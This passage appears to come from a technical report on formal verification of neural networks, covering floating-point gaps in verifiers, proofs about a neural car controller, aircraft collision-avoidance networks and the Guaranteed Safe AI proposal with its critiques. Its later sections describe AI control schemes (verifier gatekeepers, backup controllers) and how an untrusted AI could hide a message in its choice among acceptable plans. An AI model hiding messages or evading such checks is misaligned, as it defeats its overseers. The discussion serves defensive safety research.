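The last line describes an unwanted output, so the property holds if nothing satisfies all three assertions. The new version can also compare two runs of a network, for example to check whether a larger input always leads to a larger output.

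Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to confirm that its definitions fit together. The Agda version can also serve as a basis for proofs about verifiers, since proving that a verifier answers a question correctly requires an exact definition of the question.

The meaning of a question also depends on the network, which is stored in a separate ONNX file. ONNX has no formal definition. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format but has not announced a release date. The Agda version therefore lists what such a definition must provide, such as the types of numbers and the function that each network computes, and leaves the details open. If ONNX changes, only those details have to change.

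### The order of addition

In the example, `float32` means that the question is about 32-bit numbers. Many verifiers nevertheless reason about real numbers, and the difference can matter because computer addition depends on order. In double precision, the common 64-bit format,

```
(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³  =  0
(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1  =  1
```

The format has room for 53 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. The computer rounds the sum to 2⁵³.

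Each unit in a network adds up many products, often thousands. A graphics processor adds them in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once. The order may also change from one run to the next. The network that runs therefore differs slightly from the function in the proof, and it may give different outputs for the same input.

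Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, examine what this means for interval bounds. They consider a verifier that computes an interval for a sum in one particular order, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at each step. Their Proposition 6.1 has two parts:

- The interval always contains the exact sum.
- If the verifier's order gives the smallest floating-point result of all the possible orders, then no order gives a result below the interval. If it gives the largest, then no order gives a result above the interval.

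So if the computer can use only one order and the verifier uses the same order, the interval contains the computer's result.

Proposition 6.2 covers computers that may add numbers in any order. For any such computer, there is a sum, and an order for the verifier to use, for which the interval misses a result the computer can produce. With the numbers above, for example, a verifier that computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 doesn't need to round, so its interval contains only 1, but a computer that adds in the other order gets 0.

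Linear bounds have the same problem, because for a sum of fixed numbers they reduce to intervals. Running the verifier with more digits does not help, since that only approximates the exact sum more closely. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't help in general either. In the experiments, all the tested verifiers certified networks whose behaviour could differ once deployed.

For most networks, the differences are tiny and matter only if two scores are almost equal. The competition still needs a rule for them, so its organisers run each counterexample in a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claims to have proved the property, so both tools can score with opposite answers.

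Rounding also affects proofs about the verifiers themselves. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny to verify the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides a range of inputs into smaller pieces. If this partitioning engine left a gap between two pieces, VERAPAK could miss a counterexample there. The proof uses real numbers, but VERAPAK is a Python program that uses floating-point numbers. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces by the published formula in double precision gives a sixth piece that ends at 0.6 and a seventh that starts at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between them, so the gap is harmless for a network that runs in that format, but a theorem that the pieces cover every real number in the range would be false. The team tests the Python code against the properties proved in Dafny,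 as the Cedar team does with its Rust engine.

Widening the intervals can cover every order of addition at once. With the usual rounding, the error in a double-precision sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. In the example this allows an error of about 4, so the interval would run from about −3 to 5. That includes both 0 and 1, but such wide intervals make it harder to prove anything.

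Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, though they don't offer a finished solution. They suggest running the network on a computer that always adds in the same known order, and computing the bounds in that order with the same precision and rounding. Such a proof applies only to that setup, so a new graphics card or an update to the software library may require a new proof.

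## A neural controller inside a proved system

Robustness concerns a single decision, but a controller makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the inputs to the next. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a car steered by a neural network stays on a straight road in a changing crosswind, however long it drives. The problem comes from a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore, which used a hand-written controller.

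### The car and its controller

The road is 6 metres wide. The car's position is its distance from the centre line, counted as negative on one side, so the car is on the road as long as its position is between −3 and 3. Velocity means sideways velocity. In each time step, the model computes:

```
new wind      =  wind + wind change
new position  =  position + velocity + new wind
new reading   =  new position + sensor error
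new velocity  =  velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)
```

The theorem is that if the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

The controller gets only the last two sensor readings. The proof requires it to have the following property. For every current reading x₀ and previous reading x₁ between −3.25 and 3.25,

|controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

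The term 2x₀ − x₁ estimates where the car is heading, since it equals x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), the current reading plus the latest movement. If the readings were 0.4 and then 1, the estimate is 1.6. The controller should therefore change the velocity by about −1.6, and the property allows any change between −2.85 and −0.35.

The formula x₁ − 2x₀ would do this perfectly, so the task doesn't need a neural network. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example and calls it a toy scenario. A real controller would also have to follow a route and avoid obstacles.

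### Why the car stays on the road

Let p⁻, p and p⁺ be the previous, current and next positions, and let c be the controller's latest output. Let v and w be the velocity and wind that brought the car from p⁻ to p, and Δ the next change in the wind. Then

```
p   =  p⁻ + v + w
p⁺  =  p + (v + c) + (w + Δ)
```

By the first equation, v + w = p − p⁻. Putting this into the second gives

p⁺ = 2p − p⁻ + c + Δ

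The controller does not know p and p⁻, only the readings x₀ = p + e and x₁ = p⁻ + e⁻, where e and e⁻ are the sensor errors. In terms of the readings,

p⁺ = (c + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e + e⁻ + Δ

The network's property keeps the part in brackets below 1.25 in size. The other three terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road.

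The next reading is off by at most 0.25, so it is within 3.25. The network's property and the whole calculation then apply again. If the car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity, the first step moves it by at most 1, so the first readings are in range too. By induction, the car is on the road after any number of steps.

Many automatic tools instead analyse the network and the car together, computing the range of possible positions after one step, then two, and so on. Their guarantees cover only the steps they compute, which Daggitt and colleagues put at a few hundred at most. The induction covers a drive of any length, because the bounds established at the end of each step are the ones needed at the start of the next.

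### A proof in two parts

Write N for the network, ψ(f) for "f has the required property" and Φ(f) for "a car with controller f never leaves the road". The proof has two parts:

```
ψ(N)
∀f (ψ(f) → Φ(f))
```

A neural network verifier proves the first part, by methods like those in the previous section. A proof assistant proves the second, which does not mention the weights. Substituting N for f in the second part gives ψ(N) → Φ(N), and Φ(N) then follows from the first part.

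The comparison is not the authors' own, but this last step is an instance of Gentzen's cut rule:

```
  ⇒ ψ(N)      ψ(N) ⇒ Φ(N)
 -------------------------- cut
          ⇒ Φ(N)
```

The numbers 1.25 and 3.25 occur in the lemma ψ(N) but not in the theorem about the car, and someone had to find them, as one has to find a loop invariant. If engineers retrain the network, they have to rerun only the verifier, because the proof about the car holds for every controller that satisfies ψ.

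### One specification for three kinds of tool

The property has to reach a training program, a verifier and a proof assistant, each with its own language. Writing it out three times would invite mistakes, especially as the network doesn't work in metres. It receives each reading x as (x + 4)/8, a number between 0 and 1. If a and b are the two scaled readings and y is the output, a counterexample has to satisfy

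```
0.09375 ≤ a ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ b ≤ 0.90625
y + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25   or   y + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75
```

Few people would notice a wrong digit here, and it would make the verifier prove the wrong property. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting proofs about such scaled numbers with proofs about the physical system.

Their answer is Vehicle, a small language in which the user writes the property once, in metres. Vehicle's compiler translates it three times:

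- The training program gets a loss function, which measures how badly the network violates the property. Training reduces this number but cannot guarantee that the final network has the property.
- The verifier Marabou gets two questions, one for each way of exceeding the limit. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts the numbers back into metres.
- The proof assistant gets the property and a network of which it knows nothing else.

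At first Vehicle could export only to Agda. The 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four. Each export took fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 lines of Haskell for training and verification.

### What remains trusted

The proof assistant accepts the verifier's result without checking it. In Rocq, the network's property is an axiom. In Agda, a command calls Vehicle to check whether Marabou has proved the property. The trusted base therefore includes Marabou and Vehicle's compiler as well as the proof assistant's kernel.

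Someone could also replace the network after the proof. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. When Agda rechecks the proof, Vehicle compares the hashes, and the proof fails if they differ. Rocq has this protection too, but the exports to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not yet, so their users have to track the file themselves.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report proofs in Agda that Vehicle's compiler preserves a property's meaning when translating it for training and for the verifier. The export to proof assistants has only a proof on paper, which assumes that Vehicle's type checker is correct. Marabou's certificates could remove Marabou from the trusted base, but Vehicle does not use them yet. Vehicle also treats the network as a function on real numbers, so the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic remains.

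### A device that chooses drug doses

Daggitt and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated medical device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. A network chooses each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved in Rocq that the concentration never exceeds a stated limit.

After a dose D, the concentration first rises as the body absorbs the drug, then falls as the body eliminates it:

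C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination. The concentration from a single dose peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The device waits at least this long between doses, so the concentration from every earlier dose is already falling when it gives a new one. From then on, the total concentration cannot exceed its value at that moment plus the peak of the new dose. The network's property is that this sum stays within the limit, and induction on the number of doses then proves that the total concentration always does.

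One of the files Vehicle generated has kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. If the concentration is 20, the network is allowed to give up to about 240 units.

Marabou cannot handle the exponentials in the formula, so the Rocq proof establishes that each one lies between two decimals, and Marabou works with those decimals instead. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.

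The theorem depends on a simple model that treats the body as a single volume. It also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, without the measurement error that the crosswind model allows. The verified property covers only patients who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms. A network that always gave a tiny dose would satisfy this property, although the patient would go untreated.

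### KeYmaera X and continuous motion

Time in the crosswind model advances in steps, and the theorem covers the car's position only at the end of each step. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems in which a computer makes decisions at certain moments while objects move continuously. Its programs can contain differential equations such as p′ = v, which means the position p changes at the rate v.

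In its logic, [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. The formula P → [α]Q therefore does the same job as the Hoare triple {P} α {Q}. According to *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017), the kernel combines a small set of axioms with a sequent calculus, and users see their proofs as sequents. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives this rule for a program α* that repeats α any number of times:

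```
  Γ ⇒ J, Δ      J ⇒ [α]J      J ⇒ P
 ------------------------------------ loop
            Γ ⇒ [α*]P, Δ
```

It works like Hoare's loop rule, with J as the invariant, which must also imply P.

The crosswind proof fits this pattern. We can take J to be that the car is on the road, that the last reading was off by at most 0.25, and that the car would be less than 2 metres from the centre at the next step if the wind did not change. The last condition is the formula for p⁺ without Δ, since 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.

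The program α usually contains a differential equation, and most such equations have no simple solution. KeYmaera X can often prove a property without solving the equation. For example, the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x describe motion in a circle. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0, which proves that the distance from the centre never changes without using the sines and cosines in the solution.

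Another rule, the differential cut, lets us assume a condition about the motion after proving that it always holds during that motion. The rule resembles Gentzen's cut, but it cannot always be eliminated. Platzer (2011) showed in *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* that some properties can be proved only with it.

The part of KeYmaera X that has to be correct is under 2,000 lines long, according to Platzer. However, KeYmaera X normally relies on Mathematica or Z3 for facts about real numbers, so these much larger programs are usually part of the trusted base too.

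### Advice that leads to a near collision

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine KeYmaera X with a neural network verifier. They start from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of safe actions. In a simple example from *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a car chooses its velocity v at least every T seconds, and its position p must never become negative. A suitable envelope permits any v for which p + vT ≥ 0.

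KeYmaera X proves that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe. The verifier must then prove that the network outputs a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. As with the car in the crosswind, the result holds for any length of time. But Daggitt and colleagues point out that in this earlier work people joined the two proofs on paper, not in a proof assistant.

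The main test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 relus and takes the previous advice into account. An earlier project had already proved a control envelope for such advice. Teuber and colleagues considered encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and checked eight cases, one for each previous advice:

| Previous advice | Result | Time |
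|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend at a minimum rate | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one unsafe case, the network's advice to the pilot switches from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at that rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. The long running times include a search for all the unsafe situations, which usually found the first one within an hour.

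The two "safe" results leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and both cases had counterexamples when the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) reported earlier, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, that networks of this kind can be proved safe under assumed limits on how the aircraft move. They found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. Readers therefore need the list of assumptions to interpret "safe" in either study.

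Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated airship in gusty wind. It performed very well in tests, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The tests used random gusts and missed the unlikely ones that caused trouble.

### Stronger wind and a broken sensor

Suppose the wind in the crosswind example changes by 1.5 in one step. The bound on the next position becomes 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the car may end up half a metre off the road. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car because its condition no longer holds.

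We can calculate what would restore the guarantee. If the wind changes by at most W, the sensor error is at most E, and the network's deviation from x₁ − 2x₀ is less than D, the car stays on the road as long as

D + 3E + W ≤ 3

For W = 1.5 and E = 0.25, D can be 0.75. The existing network may already be that accurate, which the verifier can check. If so, only the numbers in the proof about the car need to change.

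A single strong gust affects the calculation for only one step. If the car stays on the road, its next reading is still in range and the guarantee applies again. If the reading exceeds 3.25, the property no longer restricts the network's output, and the proof does not show that the car will return to the road.

The model also allows winds that no real car could withstand. The wind may increase by 1 in every step, so after 100 steps it can push the car sideways by 100 metres per step. The theorem still applies because the model doesn't limit the sideways velocity the controller can build up to compensate.

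Platzer warns that a proof about a model makes a real system safe only if the model fits that system. Proving a model of a bouncing ball, for example, would not make a car safer, even if the file were named "car". KeYmaera X can generate monitors that check whether the running system's behaviour still matches the model. Such a monitor might detect a change in the wind, but something else would then have to keep the car on the road.

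A broken sensor is harder to detect. Suppose the sensor gets stuck at 0 just before the wind rises to 1 and remains at 1. The network's specification allows it to leave the velocity unchanged after two readings of 0. The car then moves to 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres from the centre, leaving the road by the fourth step, although the network has still met its specification. A monitor that relies on the same sensor would receive a series of zeros, as it would if the car were driving straight ahead in still air.

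## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the objections to it

The crosswind proof needs equations for the car and the wind, a definition of safety, and a way to prove that the car meets that definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems supply the equivalents of all three. The paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that tests alone cannot give enough confidence, because an attacker may find a failure that the testers missed. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

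### World model, specification and verifier

A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets it. The strongest result is a proof that no unacceptable effect can occur. Often the most one can hope for is a limit on its probability:

P(A violates S, according to W) ≤ δ, for every W in M

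Here A is the AI system, S is the specification, δ is the accepted risk, say one in a million, and M is a set of world models.

M contains more than one model because some probabilities are unknown. A single model can include a probability that engineers have measured, such as how often a pump fails. When nobody knows how likely something is, M includes a model for each possibility, and the limit has to hold in all of them. The crosswind model treats the wind this way. Such a description is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can happen, and perhaps more.

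The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. Cedar's engine similarly approves or rejects an agent's tool calls, but it doesn't check their consequences.

Dalrymple and colleagues also estimate how much errors in the model weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the system acts once a minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 24% after a day. Keeping it above 99% for a day requires an ε of about seven in a million. An ε measured in ordinary operation may also be far too low once an adversary looks for situations that the model gets wrong.

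### Hardware that runs only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro had already made a more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification and the recipient's computer can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs whose proofs have been checked, and similar checks in drones, laboratories and factories.

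They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, each step would require a proof of safety, so the design program would not output the virus, the synthesis machine would not start, and the drones would not fly.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed AI systems would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code, with no expected loss of performance. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, doesn't depend on that prediction, because it also allows an untrusted neural network whose outputs a verifier checks.

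Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. This is true of proofs, but the programs that check them can be wrong, and two checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A very small checker reduces this risk, and the Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has 300 lines of Python.

### A DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens

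Both papers mention a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety. The simplest specification uses a list L of forbidden sequences. For every order r and every sequence s,

the machine produces s in response to r → s contains no sequence in L

To prove this about a real machine, one would have to formalise at least the following:

- **The forbidden sequences.** DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so a list is easy to write. But the building blocks of proteins have about three spellings each in DNA, on average, so a protein with 300 of them has roughly 10¹⁴³ spellings. The rule therefore has to compare proteins, and someone has to decide how similar two proteins must be to count as the same.
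- **The orders.** A customer could order a pathogen in pieces and join them later. The rule has to cover a customer's whole history, and perhaps orders from other machines.
- **The control program.** It has to refuse forbidden orders and send the pumps the right commands for all others. This is ordinary software verification, as with seL4.
- **The chemistry.** Synthesis sometimes attaches a wrong letter, so a permitted order can occasionally yield a forbidden sequence. The guarantee therefore needs a probability, based on measured error rates.
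- **Tampering.** Someone could open the machine and operate the pumps directly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the machine's cryptographic keys.

Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the easier tasks, because it does not need a complex specification or world model. They describe a much harder version, in which an AI system verifies that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit for any sequence, including new ones. A list is not enough for this version, which needs a world model that relates the structure of molecules to disease.

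### Incomplete rules and unknown starting states

Andrew Dickson published one of the most substantial criticisms in 2024, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while sciences such as biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Even with complete rules, one would have to measure the starting state of the relevant part of the world in great detail. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified its landing software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. He also argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

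Omohundro replies that simulation is not the only way to prove something about a physical system. One of his examples is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m·x″ = −k·x, where x is the weight's distance from its resting point. With v for its velocity, its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The rate of change of the energy E is mv·v′ + kx·v = −kxv + kxv = 0, so E stays constant. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. The proof needs only an upper limit on the starting energy, not the exact starting state. Omohundro's broader answer is that engineers can design systems so that proofs like this exist, and should not expose the public to systems for which they don't.

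This is a good answer for machines, which people can design to make proofs easy, but not for the human body. For viruses, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on overapproximation. One would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane each time. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the paper concedes that the broader defence system built on it is too hard for current capabilities. The test also covers less than the specification of Dalrymple and colleagues, which includes toxic substances, because some toxins kill a cell from outside by making holes in its membrane.

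The disagreement is over whether a model can be sound and still permit useful actions. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a model can allow every outcome. For example, a model in which a person may do anything after reading a message is sound, but the verifier would have to reject every message, because any of them might be followed by a murder. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that models can be both sound and useful "risible", and another asks how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology. The essay recommends the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

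Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and it lets outsiders dispute a particular assumption. They further argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan it might approve. People also don't have to be able to read the attacker's model.

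### Harm, pedestrians and narrower specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but applying them requires detailed knowledge of the situation. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a drug, whether the advice is harmful depends on the drug, the patient, and what would have happened otherwise. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

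A measurable substitute for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system searches for plans that score well on the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The program that met its sorting specification by returning an empty list is a small example.

A common reply is to specify a narrower property of the whole system, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues attribute to their co-author Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues. Even without a formula for "pedestrian", one can require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object in its path. This requirement refers only to positions and speeds.

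The difficulty remains because the car still has to detect the objects. The proof needs an assumption about how often its detectors fail, and that number comes from tests. For example, if a camera and a laser scanner each miss one object in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same object only once in a million. Thick fog can affect both at once, and then the real risk is much higher, even though every step of the calculation is valid.

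### What undecidability rules out

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) states that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. People often support such claims with Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops.

To see why, suppose that a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that receives the text of a program P and runs H to check whether P stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. If we give D its own text, it stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

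No program can decide safety in general either. If a program P has no access to a dangerous valve, and we add a command at the end of P that opens the valve, the new program opens it exactly if P stops. A perfect test for valve safety would therefore also be a perfect test for stopping.

These theorems rule out a single test that gives the right answer for all programs, but it is still possible to prove properties of particular programs, for example that the loop that adds up a buffer stops. A verifier can also answer "not proved" and refuse to run a program, though it will then reject some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of set theory and opens the valve if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the valve stays shut, but by Gödel's second theorem set theory cannot prove this. An engineer who needs a safe valve has no reason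 to control it with such a program. Restricting the programming language also helps. Cedar's rules, for example, always finish because Cedar has no loops.

*On Controllability of AI* also quotes the intuition that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. People have proved quite a lot about the seL4 operating system kernel, but its developers kept it small for that purpose.

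Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem only guarantees that the property fails under some interpretation of the axioms, which need not match the real world. For example, if set theory is consistent, the valve program above is safe, but set theory cannot prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion is correct in principle for a computer with finite memory, because a proof could check every state. However, even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ states, so a system can be safe without a proof that anyone could find or store.

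### Plans from an untrusted system

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover short periods at best. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that short periods can be enough if a simple backup controller is available. Engineers first prove that the backup keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in some set R. Before each action of the AI, the verifier computes every state the action could lead to. If they are all in R, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup takes over. By induction the system never leaves R, even though the verifier checks only a step or two ahead and nobody has verified the AI.

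This works only where a safe fallback exists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

An AI could also hide a message in a plan that meets the specification. If there are 1,024 acceptable delivery schedules, its choice among them can carry 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The essay proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, a choice that carries one bit. Many practical problems have more than one good solution, so the essay also allows a weaker rule that limits the number of bits.

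Dickson also asks how users could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The essay suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A hash can show that a network's file is unchanged, as in Vehicle, but not that a machine's wiring matches its design. For that, someone has to inspect the machine or trust its manufacturer.

### The part that is furthest from existing

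Proofs about trained networks cover much less than this proposal would require. A robustness theorem does not cover what happens after the network's decision. The crosswind proof does cover the consequences, but its model of the world consists of a straight road, a few equations and a wind with known limits.

Of the three parts, the verifier is closest to existing. Nobody can verify a large language model directly, but the proposal can avoid this by having the model write a plan or program together with a proof, which existing proof checkers can check.

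Specifications exist for many narrow tasks, and engineers can often choose a narrower specification when the general one is too hard. The world model is the component furthest from existing, at least for systems that deal with people in open-ended ways. The effects of such systems depend on what people do next, and narrowing the specification helps only by leaving out some of those effects. Engineers also cannot specify harm in terms of outcomes without a model that predicts them.

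### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas that this report describes is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 paper. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The University of Oxford reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

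The plan has changed twice since then. ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but general models improved faster than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he would probably have selected no team, because he now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

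ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that the rapid progress of AI had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

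The physical applications had not reached the planned guarantees when ARIA changed course. One team, working on the supply of medicines, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and modelled its processes mathematically. ARIA reported in 2026 that the team was still building and testing AI solutions with industrial partners.

The demonstrations in software are stronger. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which expert testers carried out sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA reviews further applications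 every quarter.

This is a retreat from the most ambitious part of the original plan, but it is not evidence that this part is impossible. Software is easier to model than a supply chain, and the need for secure software has become more urgent.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that guaranteeing even simple properties of software required much expert labour, and they proposed training AI systems to do most of it. AI systems have since taken on much of this work, including writing proofs about Signal's code. Dickson had agreed that AI would probably help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications.

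AI systems can also draft a model, point out a hidden assumption, or find a case where two versions of a specification disagree. But only measurements can show whether a model is accurate, whoever wrote it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme develops tools to help people review them.

For the DNA synthesiser, an AI system might soon prove overnight that the control program refuses every sequence on the list. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and engineers would have to measure how often the chemistry adds the wrong base. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable risk, ideally by collective deliberation, so choosing δ is a political decision.
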